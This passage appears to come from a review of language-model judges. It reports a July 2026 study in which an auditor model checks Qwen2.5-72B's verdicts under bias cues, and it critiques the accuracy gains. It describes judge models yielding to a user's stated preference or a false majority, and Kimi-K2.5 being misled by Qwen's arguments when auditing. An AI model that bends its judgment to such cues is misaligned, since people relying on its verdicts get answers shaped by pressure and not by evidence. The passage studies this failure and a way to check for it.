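Another option is to have a different model, the auditor, review the judge's work. In July 2026, *Chain-of-Models* (Wang, Lou and colleagues) tested this with Qwen2.5-72B as the judge. The auditor received the question, the cue, and Qwen's written reasoning and answer, then gave the final verdict. Its prompt did not mention bias. The researchers expected a model from another developer to catch errors that Qwen would leave uncorrected in its own reasoning.

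On exam questions, accuracy depended on which model was the auditor. Across four cues, Qwen alone was right 80.5% of the time. Using GPT-4o as the auditor for every cue raised this to 82.4%, and choosing the auditor separately for each cue raised it to 88.4%. GPT-4o was the best auditor against a false majority, an expert's endorsement and a distraction. When the user stated a preference for the wrong answer, accuracy went from 65.5% to 64.0% with GPT-4o as the auditor and to 89.0% with GLM-5.

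A model that resists a cue when it answers alone can still be poor at reviewing another model's reasoning. Kimi-K2.5 was right on 87.5% of questions with a false majority when it worked alone, but on only 40.0% when it reviewed Qwen's reasoning. Qwen's arguments for wrong answers seem to have misled it more than the false majority did.

In each set-up, the extra model must read the judge's full reasoning, so every verdict requires two models. The best system also needs information about which cue is present, which Wang and colleagues assume it has. It is unclear what the first judge contributes, because GLM-5 alone was right on 88.5% of the questions with a stated user preference, almost the same as when it audited Qwen. A developer who can send the question to GLM-5 could use it as the judge instead.

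On preference pairs, the researchers tested only the bias caused by a user's stated preference. Using GPT-4o as auditor raised Qwen's accuracy from 25.5% to 53.0%, a larger gain than any on the exam questions. But choosing randomly between two answers would score 50%, and GPT-4o alone scored 58.5%. Qwen's original accuracy was also arguably better than 25.5%, because a user's stated preference, like an alleged majority, is relevant evidence on a question of taste.
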